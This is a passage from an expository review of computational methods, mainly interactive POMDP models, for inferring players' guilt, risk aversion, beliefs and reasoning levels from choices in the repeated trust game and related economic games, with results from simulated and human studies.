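The later model fits starting beliefs about irritability but keeps the even start for guilt. It allows five:

| Starting belief | Initial probability that the partner is not irritable | Total of the starting counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 99.9% | 400.4 |
| Optimistic | 67% | 6 |
| Realistic | 50% | 0.8 |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 6 |
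| Fatalistic | 0.02% | 400.4 |

The totals matter because each round adds at most 1 to any count. An "ignorant" player would remain more than 90 per cent sure that its partner is not irritable even after ten rounds of the strongest possible evidence that it is, while a "realistic" player could change its mind after one. The observer therefore has to estimate both a player's starting belief and how firmly the player holds it.

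The same model gives the trustee a belief about how much the investor dislikes risk. She never revises this belief, so the observer fits it as one of eight fixed values.

### When the player learns differently from the observer

The observer in the worked example ended with a probability of 0.93 for g = 1. In Hula and colleagues' model, an investor who starts with the same equal probabilities and sees the same even split ends with only 0.48, because he adds each likelihood to a count that started at 1.

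Since no likelihood can exceed 1, one round can raise a guilt weight from one count in three to at most two in four, so the investor's belief in it cannot pass one half after a single return, however revealing. The exact rule multiplies by the likelihoods, so only their ratio matters, and here the ratio of g = 1 to g = 0.4 is 13 to 1. The counting rule would make more sense for an investor who met a different trustee each round and wanted to know how common each kind was. An investor with one partner for the whole game should update his beliefs much faster.

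The gap persists as the game goes on. These are the probabilities each rule gives to g = 1 when the investor sends everything each time and assumes, as a level-0 investor does, that the trustee never plans ahead:

| What the trustee has returned | Exact rule | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half, once | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Half, twice | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Half, seven times | almost 1 | 0.75 |
| Half, seven times, then nothing | 0.9998 | 0.65 |

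In the last row, the exact learner hardly reacts when the trustee keeps everything. A trustee with g = 0.4 who never planned ahead would split evenly seven times in a row only about once in a hundred million games, so the learner treats a slip by a guilty trustee as more likely. The trustee may instead have been coaxing the investor, which a level-0 investor does not consider. Exact updating can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion if the model of the partner is wrong.

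When the observer replays the game, it has to use the player's learning rule, even if its own inference applies Bayes' rule exactly. For example, suppose a level-0 investor with no guilt, who considers only the current round, sends 20 and gets 30 back. In the next round, he keeps all his money 44 per cent of the time if he learns by counting, but only 4 per cent of the time if he learns exactly. An observer who sees him keep everything then, and wrongly assumes that he learns exactly, will probably conclude that he started out very suspicious or chooses erratically.

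This problem has arisen with real data. Hula and colleagues found that Xiang and colleagues had assumed that level-0 investors do not learn at all. With that assumption, the average score for the investors was 11.98. When Hula and colleagues removed it and left the precision at 1, the model fitted investors worse than random choice did. More than half of the 195 investors had been classed as level 0, so their classifications depended heavily on an assumption about learning that the classification did not test.

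### The cost of trying every candidate

The observer has to solve the planning problem separately for each candidate, at every point where the player chose. The first model of Hula and colleagues has only 15 distinct kinds of investor and 9 of trustee, because higher levels make no difference to a player who considers only the current round. Their later model allows 28,800 combinations of parameter values for each player.

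In the sampling method, the number of imagined games falls steadily from the full number in round one to a tenth of it in round ten. A program that begins with 25,000 therefore plays 137,500 imagined games to score one candidate on one real game. Because these games are samples, the likelihood is slightly random. To reduce this variation, the researchers first try simple strategies that send or return the same fraction every time, so that the search does not settle too early on a nearly optimal opening move. They report that a computer cluster can analyse tens of players per hour.

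One way to speed up the exact calculation is to run it on graphics processors. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the memo language arranges nested models as large arrays of numbers, so that graphics processors can work on all the entries at once. This suits inversion because the candidates are independent of one another and all require the same operations. The project page for *memo* reports speed-ups of 3,000 times or more for running models and fitting them to data. But the program still enumerates every possibility, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the horizon.

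### Training a network to propose the answer

Amortized inference moves most of the computation to a training stage. A program simulates many agents with known settings, and a neural network learns to infer those settings from the agents' behaviour. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each new case takes very little time.

Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, apply this to the interactive POMDP. They train one network per level, starting at the bottom, and use the lower-level networks to produce training data for the next. The networks only propose hypotheses. The program weights each hypothesis by its probability under the full model, divided by the probability with which the network proposed it, so a hypothesis proposed too often gets a smaller weight.

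In the first test, Alice wants to put two particular blocks side by side on a grid with ten blocks, which gives 45 possible goals. Bob must work out her goal before he can help or hinder her. An observer watches both and has to decide whether Bob is helping or hindering, so it must infer what Bob has inferred about Alice. Exact inference considers all 90 combinations of Alice's goal and Bob's intent, while the network-guided method reached comparable accuracy with six.

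The network that proposed Alice's goal was right only about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for random guessing. That was enough, because the weighting step sorts good proposals from bad ones. Accuracy was much lower with random proposals and the same weighting. A network trained to predict Bob's goal directly, without a planning model, also did poorly.

The second test was a simulated road junction with three cars, where the observer had to predict each driver's next action. Drivers could not see everything, and they honked if they thought another driver had not noticed a car. The observer predicted about as accurately with nine hypotheses as with all 72. The direct network never correctly predicted a honk, which depends on what one driver thinks another has seen. The method still outperformed the simpler alternatives when the researchers added a fourth car or made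 one driver inattentive, although it had not been trained on either case.

These results show that a network can approximate the posterior of a nested model with little computation, at least up to level 2, the highest level Jha and colleagues tried. They are weaker evidence that a network can infer the mind of a real agent, because the program that generated the test behaviour used the same kind of planner as the observer. The inattentive driver is the only test in which an agent departs from the assumed model, and it departs only mildly.

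Later work has further reduced the computation needed. In *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (2024), the program solves the game repeatedly during training but does not need to when inferring a player's objective. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) reports drawing 1,000 samples from the posterior over an opponent's objective in about 7 milliseconds. The older method used for comparison searches for a single maximum likelihood estimate during the game. The samples let a planner prepare for two possible objectives when the evidence fits both. Both papers' methods infer an opponent's objective but not its beliefs about its partner.

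*NestRL* deals with nested beliefs, but its purpose is to help an agent choose well with a partner of unknown type. Its agents compress the history of play into a learned set of numbers that replaces the explicit belief update at each level. An observer who wanted to know the partner's guilt weight would still have to interpret those numbers. Jha and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier network of this kind, which could produce actions from goals but could not infer goals from actions.

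Another shortcut is to have a language model estimate how likely each action is under a given goal and belief, instead of solving a planning problem. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this in *MMToM-QA*, using a fine-tuned model to study a person searching a simulated home for an object. If the person walks past a wine glass without picking it up, they are probably looking for something else. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses the same kind of posterior and keeps a running total of how much better one hypothesis explains the actions than another, adding one term for each new action. Neither method handles an agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs.

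*AutoToM* (2025) can model what one agent thinks another is thinking, at any number of levels, but it simplifies severely by drawing a single possible state from the first agent's belief. If an investor was 48 per cent sure of a guilty trustee, that calculation would treat the investor as certain about what the trustee was like. This removes the uncertainty that causes much of the caution in the trust game.

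### What a person believes about a robot

*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) uses the interactive POMDP to infer what people believe about a robot's strategy. In the experiment, 102 people steered a character across a grid, past a virtual robot, to a goal. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the player. The researchers told participants which strategy to expect and let them begin only after they had correctly predicted a sample move, so the researchers knew each participant's true belief and could check the inferred belief against it.

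The program then estimated that belief from the person's movements alone. It computed how probable the path was under each of the four beliefs, using the same softmax rule and product of probabilities as in the trust game. For the 92 people whose data was not used to set the model's rewards, the belief it ranked most probable was correct 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The correct belief was among its top two 78.5 per cent of the time.

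It tended to confuse the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed spot, and the random robot with the chasing one. People can safely pass close to the first pair but need to keep their distance from the second, so they take similar paths whichever robot in a pair they think they are facing. An observer can recover a belief only to the extent that it changes what the person does. It is similarly hard to infer what a greedy level-0 investor thinks of the trustee if he sends little regardless.

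Brooks and Szafir's task was also easier than the trust game because they knew the person's goal and assumed that the person's belief stayed fixed during each trial. When they inferred the goal and the belief together, their estimates of the goal were not clearly better than when they treated the robot only as an obstacle.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) lets the belief change but leaves out planning. In its task, a person teaches a virtual learner one of 24 rules for sorting cards into two bins. The learner tracks what the teacher thinks it knows, using the interactive POMDP's belief updates without solving the rest of the model, which takes the most computation. It considers several kinds of teacher, some with biases such as expecting to see their existing beliefs confirmed, and shifts probability towards those whose predicted actions match the teacher's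 actual actions. If the learner detects a mismatch between what it knows and what the teacher seems to think it knows, it tells the teacher, for instance, that another rule is still possible.

In an analysis of 30 participants, people chose more informative cards when teaching a learner that modeled their beliefs than when teaching one that did not. This held even after turns when both learners gave the same kind of one-sentence feedback, which suggests that the timing of the feedback mattered as well as its content. The result is indirect evidence that the learner inferred beliefs accurately, since feedback can be useful without an accurate estimate of what the teacher thinks.

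*Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024) replaces the hand-built model with one learned from recorded movements of people and robots. An observer using this method could avoid specifying in advance how people plan or update their beliefs, but would need examples of the kind of agent being observed. The trust-game model can be applied to a new player without such examples, if the player chooses and learns roughly as the model assumes.

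## How well has the method worked on simulated players and on people?

The first check is a parameter recovery test, which shows whether the method works on players who choose and learn exactly as the model assumes. Researchers give simulated players known settings, generate games from the model, fit the model to those games without using the settings, and compare the estimated settings with the true ones.

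### Recovering known settings

Ray and colleagues tested the method on 450 simulated pairs. The simulated trustees had guilt weights from 0 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 1, but the observer considered only weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which made the test slightly harder than it would have been with matching weights. The observer still distinguished uncooperative trustees from cooperative ones, though no simulated trustee had a weight close to 0.5, where the two kinds would be hardest to separate. The observer overestimated the levels of low-guilt trustees, largely because levels 1 and 2 are equivalent for trustees.

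Hula and colleagues simulated 2,025 games, 15 for each pairing of 15 kinds of investor with 9 kinds of trustee. They recovered guilt weights very reliably for both players but slightly overestimated trustees' levels. Since all the trustees were at level 0 or level 1, they must sometimes have mistaken a level-0 trustee, who ignores the investor's opinion of her, for one who tries to influence it.

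The largest error involved investors with a planning horizon of P = 7 who played trustees with P = 2. The fit often gave these investors a horizon of 2 as well. A long horizon helps an investor only if there is trust to build or protect in later rounds, and a short-sighted trustee prevents this by taking too much too early. The investor then makes much the same choices whether he looks two rounds ahead or seven, so both settings give those choices about the same probability. Trustees' horizons were easier to recover because a trustee mainly reacts to what she has just received, and a short-sighted investor changes her play much less than a short-sighted trustee changes an investor's.

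More rounds against the same trustee would probably reveal little about such an investor's planning horizon, but a few rounds against a far-sighted trustee might reveal a lot. So an estimate of one player's settings depends partly on who the other player was.

Hula and colleagues conclude that ten rounds are enough for good estimates, at least when the model itself generated the behaviour. Their simulated players had the same choice precision, starting beliefs and learning rule that the observer assumed, so the test could not have exposed errors in those assumptions.

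### Fitting 195 pairs of people

The 195 pairs in Xiang and colleagues' data came from four groups, and all the investors were healthy:

| Group | Pairs | Trustees | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 48 | Healthy and anonymous | Students |
| Personal | 54 | Healthy, met the investor before the game | Students |
| Borderline | 55 | Diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, anonymous | Similar social and economic status to the trustees |
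| Low-status controls | 38 | Healthy and anonymous, similar status to the borderline group | Similar status to the trustees |

Borderline personality disorder is a condition that often involves unstable relationships and sudden breakdowns of trust.

The average scores below are negative log-likelihoods for ten choices, so lower is better. Dividing a score by ten and reversing the logarithm gives the typical probability the model assigned to each of a person's choices.

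| Model | Investors' score | Probability per choice | Trustees' score | Probability per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.1 | 0.20 | 16.1 | 0.20 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 11.98 | 0.30 | 15.6 | 0.21 |
| Hula and colleagues | 11.7 | 0.31 | 11.7 | 0.31 |

Both models predict investors better than chance, but far from well. The earlier model did not predict trustees significantly better than chance, so its estimates of how much trustees cared about equality meant little. The later model did, but its longer horizon cannot be the main reason, because a version with a horizon of only two rounds also predicted trustees significantly better than chance.

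A more likely reason is that Hula and colleagues lowered the choice precision, λ, from 1 to one third. At high precision, a single surprising choice can make a player's score much worse. If a trustee with g = 1 keeps all 60 units in the last round, that choice adds about 30 to her score when λ is 1, but only about 10 when λ is one third.

These scores measure how well the model fits the same choices that the researchers used to pick each player's settings. Predicting choices left out of the fit would be a harder test. Xiang and colleagues compared their model with a simple reinforcement learner, which adjusts its choices according to past rewards and includes a penalty for unequal payoffs. This was a weak comparison, because at its best setting the learner learned nothing and chose at random.

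A good fit to investors' choices is also weak evidence that a model describes the investors correctly. In Xiang and colleagues' version, level-0 investors never learn about the trustee, and all investors choose fairly precisely. In Hula and colleagues' version, every investor learns and chooses more erratically. These quite different models give the same observed choices almost the same probability, 0.30 and 0.31.

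### Differences between the groups

Ray and colleagues had already fitted their earlier model to the two student groups, and classed 48 per cent of the trustees in the impersonal group as cooperative, against 30 per cent in the personal group. Investors also got back more of what they sent in the impersonal group, 120 per cent against 109 per cent. This agreement is reassuring but not surprising, because the classification uses those same returns.

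Xiang and colleagues placed 102 of the 195 investors at level 0, 49 at level 1 and 44 at level 2. The level-0 investors made small investments throughout. Investors at levels 1 and 2 started with large investments and earned significantly more, and the level-2 investors cut their offers towards the end. Investors who faced trustees with borderline personality disorder had lower levels than those in the impersonal group. The difference was similar for investors who faced the low-status controls, so it was not specific to the disorder.

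Xiang and colleagues write that the kind of trustee "induced" the investor's level, but differences between the investors themselves could also explain it. The impersonal group's investors were students at two research institutions, while those in the borderline and control groups came from a different population, and the two populations might have played differently against any trustee.

When Hula and colleagues refitted the data, they again found that investors had lower levels in the other three groups than in the impersonal group. They also found two differences from the impersonal group that the earlier analysis could not establish. Borderline trustees had lower guilt weights, and investors who faced borderline or low-status trustees had shorter planning horizons. Investors in the personal group had lower levels but not significantly shorter horizons. Hula and colleagues suggest that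 people who have just met their partner think less about being deceived but still play consistently.

The result about horizons looks very much like the largest error in the recovery test. If the borderline and low-status trustees played erratically, a far-sighted investor would have gained little from planning ahead and would have looked short-sighted in the fit. Hula and colleagues suggest another explanation, that investors notice planning is pointless against such a partner and actually stop planning so far ahead. The choices are consistent with both explanations. Under the first, the investor's usual horizon is unchanged, so he would plan further ahead with a better partner, whereas under the second he might do so only after noticing that the partner was worth it.

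### What the first model missed

A model can pass a recovery test and do better than chance on real players, yet still produce games unlike the ones it was fitted to. Hula and colleagues found this when they returned to the 55 borderline pairs and 38 control pairs. They simulated new games using the settings that best fit each pair, then compared them with the real games. In the borderline group, the simulated investors sent about 30 per cent more than the real investors had.

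The model also failed to predict sudden breaks in cooperation. In one pair, the trustee made a poor return in round three and the investor sent nothing in round four. The same thing happened in rounds six and seven. The trustee was much more generous in round eight, but the investor never again sent much more than a small amount, and she sent nothing in round ten. When the researchers gave the model the real history up to each break, it sent nothing in only 11 and 13.5 per cent of simulations.

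They added two features, the risk weight ω and irritation, each of which improved the average scores for the 93 pairs:

| Model | Investors' score | Probability per choice | Trustees' score | Probability per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.96 | 0.27 | 11.37 | 0.32 |
| With risk aversion | 9.68 | 0.38 | 9.5 | 0.39 |
| With irritation as well | 8.4 | 0.43 | 7.6 | 0.47 |

With both additions, average investments and returns in simulated games no longer differed significantly from the real ones. For the pair with the two breaks, the simulated investor sent nothing in 43 and 53 per cent of simulations under the full model. The trustee in that pair made only eight real choices because she twice received nothing to divide. Random choice would score 12.9 on eight choices, so her score of 10.3 under the full model is a smaller improvement over chance than it appears when compared with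 16.1, the random score for ten choices.

Most of the improvement for investors came when risk aversion was added to the model, but that step probably added a second setting too. The penalised scores that Hula and colleagues report are consistent with three settings per player before the step and five after it. Risk aversion is one of the two new settings, and the other appears to be choice precision, which the original model had fixed at one third. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting some people's choices be more consistent than others'.

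Hula and colleagues call the full model's reliance on seven settings "uncomfortable". Whether the extra settings are justified depends on how heavily the comparison penalises them. With the small-sample penalty they use, the full model scores best for both players. The ordinary version of the same criterion adds 2.3 per setting instead of 0.46. Under that version, the full model would score 32.9 for investors, slightly worse than random choice at 32.2, and the original model would be the best of the three for trustees. Ten choices are too few for either penalty to settle whether the extra settings are justified. Hula and colleagues' likelihood-ratio tests, which pool the improvement across all players, support each addition, though the evidence for irritation is much weaker for investors (p = 0.006) than for trustees.

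### Can anyone recover seven settings from ten choices?

Hula and colleagues tested recovery again for the full model. This time they gave simulated players the settings they had estimated for real people, which makes the test more realistic than an even mix of all possible settings. They found some information about every setting, but four were hard to recover:

- Irritable players often looked calm, because in many games nobody provoked them.
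- An investor's starting belief about whether the trustee was irritable was not very reliable.
- The fit tended to overestimate investors' choice precision. A lower precision shows itself only through unlikely choices, and ten rounds may contain few of them.
- A trustee's belief that the investor was very risk-averse was often wrong, perhaps because the fit confused it with irritability.

An investor with a very high ω sends little to any trustee, so ω may be almost the only setting the observer can infer. He also gives the trustee few chances to show what she is like.

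The researchers counted an estimate as a success if it matched the true value or a neighbouring one. This is reasonable for ω, which has eight possible values, because random guessing would succeed about a third of the time. Guilt has only three possible values, so if the true weight is 0.4, the middle value, every estimate counts as a success. On an even mix of the three weights, random guessing would succeed 78 per cent of the time, so a high success rate for guilt means much less in this test than in the earlier one.

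### Which group differences survived

In the full model, borderline trustees still had lower guilt weights than the controls, averaging 0.32 against 0.49. This comparison is better than the earlier one because the controls were similar to the trustees in age, IQ and socioeconomic status. But the p-value was 0.04 before any correction for the number of settings the researchers compared.

With the new model, the difference in investors' horizons was no longer significant. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier analysis, which found shorter horizons in both the borderline and the low-status groups than among the students. The new data did not include the students, and the two remaining groups may never have differed from each other.

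Hula and colleagues also found that borderline trustees were more likely than controls to be unaware that an investor might become irritated. They called a trustee "perilous" if he had no guilt, lacked this awareness, or both. Such a trustee may exploit the investor on purpose or provoke him by accident. Sixty per cent of the borderline trustees and 29 per cent of the controls were perilous. After the researchers separated perilous trustees from the rest, the average play of the borderline and control pairs no longer differed significantly.

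The 60 to 29 difference remains statistically significant after correcting for seven comparisons. But the researchers built the category from two settings that had already differed in the same data, and they say it needs testing on new players.

### A larger sample of young investors

Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues (*Multi-Round Trust Game quantifies inter-individual differences in Social Exchange*, 2020) applied the full model to 784 people aged 14 to 25, who all played as investors. They believed the trustee was another young person in the study, but it was a computer program that matched the current state of the game to a database of recorded human games.

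Using a computer trustee does not by itself invalidate the inference, because an investor's choices depend on what he believes about his partner. It also removes a weakness of the earlier comparisons, since everyone faced the same kind of trustee. The average score was 8.09, about 0.45 per choice. Recovery of the risk weight, the setting that mattered most, was very stable.

Risk aversion (ω) fell with age and IQ, and was higher among female participants. Male participants sent more and earned more, averaging 228 points against 216 for female participants. The seven settings together explained 69 per cent of the variation in how much people invested over the whole game, and ω alone explained 44 per cent. These figures show that ω is a good summary of how much a person sends, but not that risk aversion is the reason, because the researchers had estimated ω from those same investments.

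Female participants also had higher guilt weights. Consistent with this, male participants made 159 of the 247 investments of zero. An investor who sends nothing ends the round 20 ahead, which greatly lowers the utility of an investor with a high guilt weight. If he sends 5, he has 15 left and the trustee receives 15, so the two are equal before she returns anything. A person can therefore avoid inequality while trusting the partner very little. This may be why ω and g tended to rise together in the sample, with a rank correlation of 0.32. The correlation makes it harder to interpret either estimate separately.

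People with higher IQs had slightly lower theory-of-mind levels, contrary to what one might expect. Hula and colleagues explain this with simulations. Against a level-1 trustee, a level-2 investor earned 220 points and a level-4 investor earned 202, because the level-4 investor was too wary of exploitation. Against a level-3 trustee, the level-2 investor earned only 146 and the level-4 investor earned 187. The computer trustee was fairly cooperative, so a clever investor could do well by playing at level 2. On this explanation, the estimated level describes the strategy a person found useful with one partner, and the same person may be capable of deeper reasoning with another.

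### Evidence from outside the choices

Fit and recovery cannot show that the settings describe anything real, so researchers have looked for evidence that was not used in the estimates. Xiang and colleagues scanned the investors' brains during the game and examined two kinds of surprise. The first is the gap between what the trustee returned and what the investor expected. The second is the gap between what the investor sent and what he thought the trustee expected, which matters only to someone who thinks about the trustee's view of him.

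In level-0 investors, the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, responded to the first kind and not to the second. In level-2 investors, the reverse was true. The researchers had assigned the levels from choices alone, so this is some evidence that the levels reflect a real difference between people. But the first result fits badly with their own model, in which level-0 investors never learn from what the trustee returns and so would have no use for a signal of how surprising the return was.

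Hula and colleagues also compared settings from the trust game with settings from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of money and the other accepts or rejects it. They found that the two sets of settings were related in a separate group of people, which gives some reason to expect that the settings apply beyond a single game.

Other researchers have related the settings to people's life histories. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* (2018) used an interactive POMDP to study adults who all played as investors. Those who had received an early-childhood intervention planned further ahead. Planning horizon is one of the settings that depend on the partner, so a difference in it is easiest to interpret when all the investors face similar trustees.

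*A Computational Model of Non-optimal Suspiciousness in the Minnesota Trust Game* (2022) studies a different trust game and extends Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to allow a negative guilt weight. This represents spite, a willingness to make the partner worse off, and the model estimates how much spite a player expects from the partner. The model also separates general risk aversion from aversion to risks that come from another person. Expected spite was the estimate most closely related to suspicious play, and general risk aversion was associated with less trust in every condition. The researchers built the model on one sample of undergraduates and then tested it on a second. The finding about perilous trustees has not yet been tested on a second sample.

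Hula and colleagues say it is not yet known how reliable the measurements from the ten-round trust game are or what they predict. Their estimates for each of the 784 young people come from a single game. If a person's guilt or risk weight changed a lot between two games with similar partners, it would be a poor guide to how that person would treat the next partner.

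## Can a taste for equity be told apart from a belief about the partner?

An investor who sends a lot may dislike being ahead of the trustee, or he may expect her to repay him. A simplified single round shows how easily either explanation can account for the same choice. The investor can only keep his 20 units or send them all, and he considers only the current round. He believes that with probability q the trustee will split the resulting 60 units evenly, and that otherwise she will return nothing. This example leaves out envy, as does the first model of Hula and colleagues.

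If he keeps the money, he finishes 20 ahead, so his utility is 20 − 20g. If he sends it, an even split is worth 30 to him and a return of nothing is worth 0, so sending is worth 30q on average. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds that he sends is the difference between these two values, multiplied by his choice precision:

log-odds of sending = λ(30q − 20 + 20g)

His choices depend on the belief q and the guilt weight g only through the sum 30q + 20g, so raising g by 0.3 changes them as much as raising q by 0.2. He is indifferent between keeping and sending if g = 0 and q = 0.67, if both are 0.4, or if g = 1 and q = 0. In the last case he sends half the time even though he is sure that the trustee will keep everything. As long as q stays fixed, a thousand more choices would only make the estimate of the same log-odds more precise.

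The investor's envy weight, e, is another unknown. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor ends up 60 behind, which lowers his utility by 60e. With g = 0.4 and e = 0.5, he is indifferent at q = 0.7, up from 0.4 without envy. An observer whose model omits envy would attribute his caution to pessimism about the trustee or to a low guilt weight.

### What repetition adds

Repeated play helps because the trustee's returns change the investor's belief q, while g is assumed to stay the same. When the observer compares the investor's log-odds before and after a return, g cancels out and the difference is 30λ times the change in q. If the observer knows λ, it can calculate how much q changed. To infer the initial belief, it also needs a rule for how investors learn.

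One simple rule is to count. The investor begins as if he had already seen n rounds, with the trustee splitting evenly in a fraction q of them, and then adds each real round to the tally. A larger n means a firmer starting belief. With λ at one third, here is how often three different investors would send their money:

| g | Starting q | n | At first | After one even split | After one return of nothing |
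|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 2 | 73% | 88% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 8 | 73% | 88% | 71% |

If the trustee cooperates, the three are indistinguishable at first and after one even split. After a second even split, they send between 92 and 94 per cent of the time, and an observer would need a huge number of games to detect the difference. If the trustee returns nothing, their behaviour diverges immediately. The observer therefore learns much more about this investor's guilt weight from a partner who returns nothing than from one who cooperates throughout.

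Even then, the conclusion depends on the learning rule. An investor with g = 0.1 might treat a single bad return as a slip and lower q only from 0.70 to 0.69. He would go on sending 71 per cent of the time, like the investor with g = 1 in the table. More generally, an observer cannot infer from behaviour both what an agent wants and how it reasons without assuming something about one of them. The first model of Hula and colleagues fixes the starting belief, so it can fit a suspicious investor's small first investments only through his other settings, such as a low guilt weight.

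### The trustee's last round

The trustee already knows how much the investor has sent when she makes her choice, so her beliefs about him matter because of the later rounds. Before the last round, returning money to coax him into sending more later can look like a high guilt weight.

Suppose that in each early round a guilty trustee splits evenly 93 per cent of the time, and a coaxing trustee with g = 0.4 does so 80 per cent of the time. Nine even splits in a row would then favour the guilty trustee by less than 4 to 1. Coaxing has no purpose in round ten, and an even split of 60 units there favours g = 1 over g = 0.4 by about 13 to 1 at the usual precision, which is stronger evidence than the previous nine choices combined.

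But the observer gets only one such choice per game, and how informative it is depends on how much the investor sends. If he sends 10 in round ten, the trustee has 30 and he has 10, so she makes them equal by returning 10. This favours g = 1 over g = 0.4 by only about 3 to 1, because a trustee with g = 0.4 loses little by equalizing here and often does so by chance. If he sends 5, the two are already equal, so her best choice is to keep it all whatever her guilt weight, and the observer learns nothing about g. Far-sighted level-2 investors tend to send less near the end of the game, which weakens the evidence from the last round, where it should be strongest.

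In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2012) recorded in every round what a player would do if that round were the last. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. One player moved first, and neither knew whether the current round was the last. The second mover said in advance what she would do in each of four cases, depending on whether the first mover cooperated and whether the round was the last. The players then learned which case applied.

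A second mover who returns cooperation even when the game is ending must have some motive other than future gain, while one who returns it only when the game will continue is building a reputation. In an experiment with 180 people at Tilburg University, Reuben and Suetens found that most cooperation was aimed at building a reputation. Each person's motive was fairly stable from round to round, and control groups that simply played the game behaved similarly.

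The method works less well for first movers, who have to guess how the partner will respond. A first mover who stops cooperating in the last round may have been selfish all along, or may expect the partner to defect. The investor in the trust game also moves first, so the last investment still depends on both preference and belief.

A drop in cooperation in the last round also doesn't show that a player planned well. In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens designed games in which cooperating only while the game continues is a mistake for anyone who wants to maximise their own earnings, whatever they believe about the partner. This was still one of the most common cooperative strategies. An observer who assumes accurate planning could infer from such a drop that the player expected generosity to increase her earnings, when she may have been following a habit.

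### Asking players what they believe

If researchers cannot infer beliefs from choices, they can ask participants to state them. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, did this with 394 students, who played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with randomly assigned partners. After each round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing. Mutual defection paid each player 25. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the partner earned 12. Mutual cooperation paid each player 32, 40 or 48, depending on the student's group.

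At the start of each game, students chose one of ten complete strategies, such as always defecting, or tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. In the first and last games, they also estimated what percentage of the other students chose each strategy, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. In the first game, students didn't know this question was coming until after they had chosen, so it could not have influenced their choice.

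Levels in this study apply to strategies for a whole game, and they are numbered differently from those in the trust-game models. A level-0 player picks one of the ten strategies at random. A level-1 player believes everyone else is at level 0, so it chooses the strategy that earns the most against level-0 players. A level-2 player believes everyone else is at level 1, so it chooses the strategy that earns the most against level-1 players.

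Players at different levels of reasoning can choose the same strategy. When mutual cooperation paid only 32, always defecting was the best response both to random play (level 1) and to others who always defect (level 2). One student chose it and was certain that everyone else would too, so Gill and Rosokha classed the student as level 2. Another chose it but expected half of the others to always defect and half to play a version of tit for tat that punishes each defection twice. These beliefs fit neither level. An observer who saw only their choices could not have distinguished these two students from each other or from a level-1 player.

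To classify everyone, the researchers had to decide how much error to allow. They measured error as the proportion of the possible payoff a student lost, both by choosing a strategy that was not the best given her stated beliefs and by holding beliefs that differed from those of the level in question. If they allowed almost no error, hardly anyone fitted either level. If they allowed a lot, many students fitted both. They settled on the tolerance that placed the most students in exactly one level, which was a loss of 11 to 12 per cent:

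| Consistent with | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even with stated beliefs, the method gave a single level to only 35 per cent of students in the first game and 40 per cent in the last. Gill and Rosokha assigned the students who fitted both levels to whichever one their beliefs were closer to. The share at level 1 then fell from 42 per cent in the first game to 29 per cent in the last, while the share at level 2 rose from 28 to 37 per cent. The shift towards level 2 with experience appears under both classifications. Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were also more likely to be at level 2. This is some evidence from outside the game that the levels describe a real difference.

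The study distinguishes beliefs from one another, but not from a taste for equity. Its "best response" is the strategy that earns the player the most money. In the first game, when mutual cooperation paid 32, only students who fitted neither level chose to cooperate unconditionally. Gill and Rosokha take this as a sign that that group includes unsophisticated players. But a student willing to give up money to benefit her partner could have made the same choice deliberately.

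### Estimating beliefs and preferences together

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, also used stated beliefs to estimate preferences. In their ultimatum game, a proposer suggested how to divide 10 euros, and if the responder rejected the division, both got nothing. A proposer may offer a nearly equal division because they dislike inequality or because they fear the responder will reject a lower offer. The economist Charles Manski had pointed out that researchers usually dealt with this ambiguity by assuming what proposers believed, for example that they knew the true acceptance rate.

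The 377 proposers came from a representative panel of Dutch households. Each chose one of eight divisions, then estimated how many people out of 100 would accept or reject each of the eight. The model uses a version of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function in which the utility lost to inequality need not be proportional to its size. It multiplies the utility of each division by the probability the proposer assigns to the responder accepting it.

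Bellemare and colleagues did not treat the stated probabilities as exact measures of belief. Proposers who estimated how many people would accept were more pessimistic than those who estimated how many would reject, although the two questions are equivalent. The researchers therefore assumed that the belief behind a choice lies between the answers to the two versions. They also allowed beliefs and preferences to be related, and found that proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance tended to be less averse to being behind. An observer who assumed that the two were independent could mistake some of the effect of a preference for the effect of a belief.

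The researchers compared this model with one that assumed every proposer knew the true acceptance rates. The second model overestimated how many young proposers would offer 1.50 euros by almost 11 percentage points. The models differed even more clearly in predicting the choices of 260 other people in a dictator game, where the recipient has to accept whatever the proposer gives. Beliefs about acceptance don't matter there, so the predictions depend on the estimated preferences. The most common gift was 4.50 euros. The model with stated beliefs predicted this correctly and came close to the overall pattern, though it predicted too many gifts of 5.50. The model with assumed beliefs predicted that 67 per cent would give nothing and almost nobody would give 4.50.

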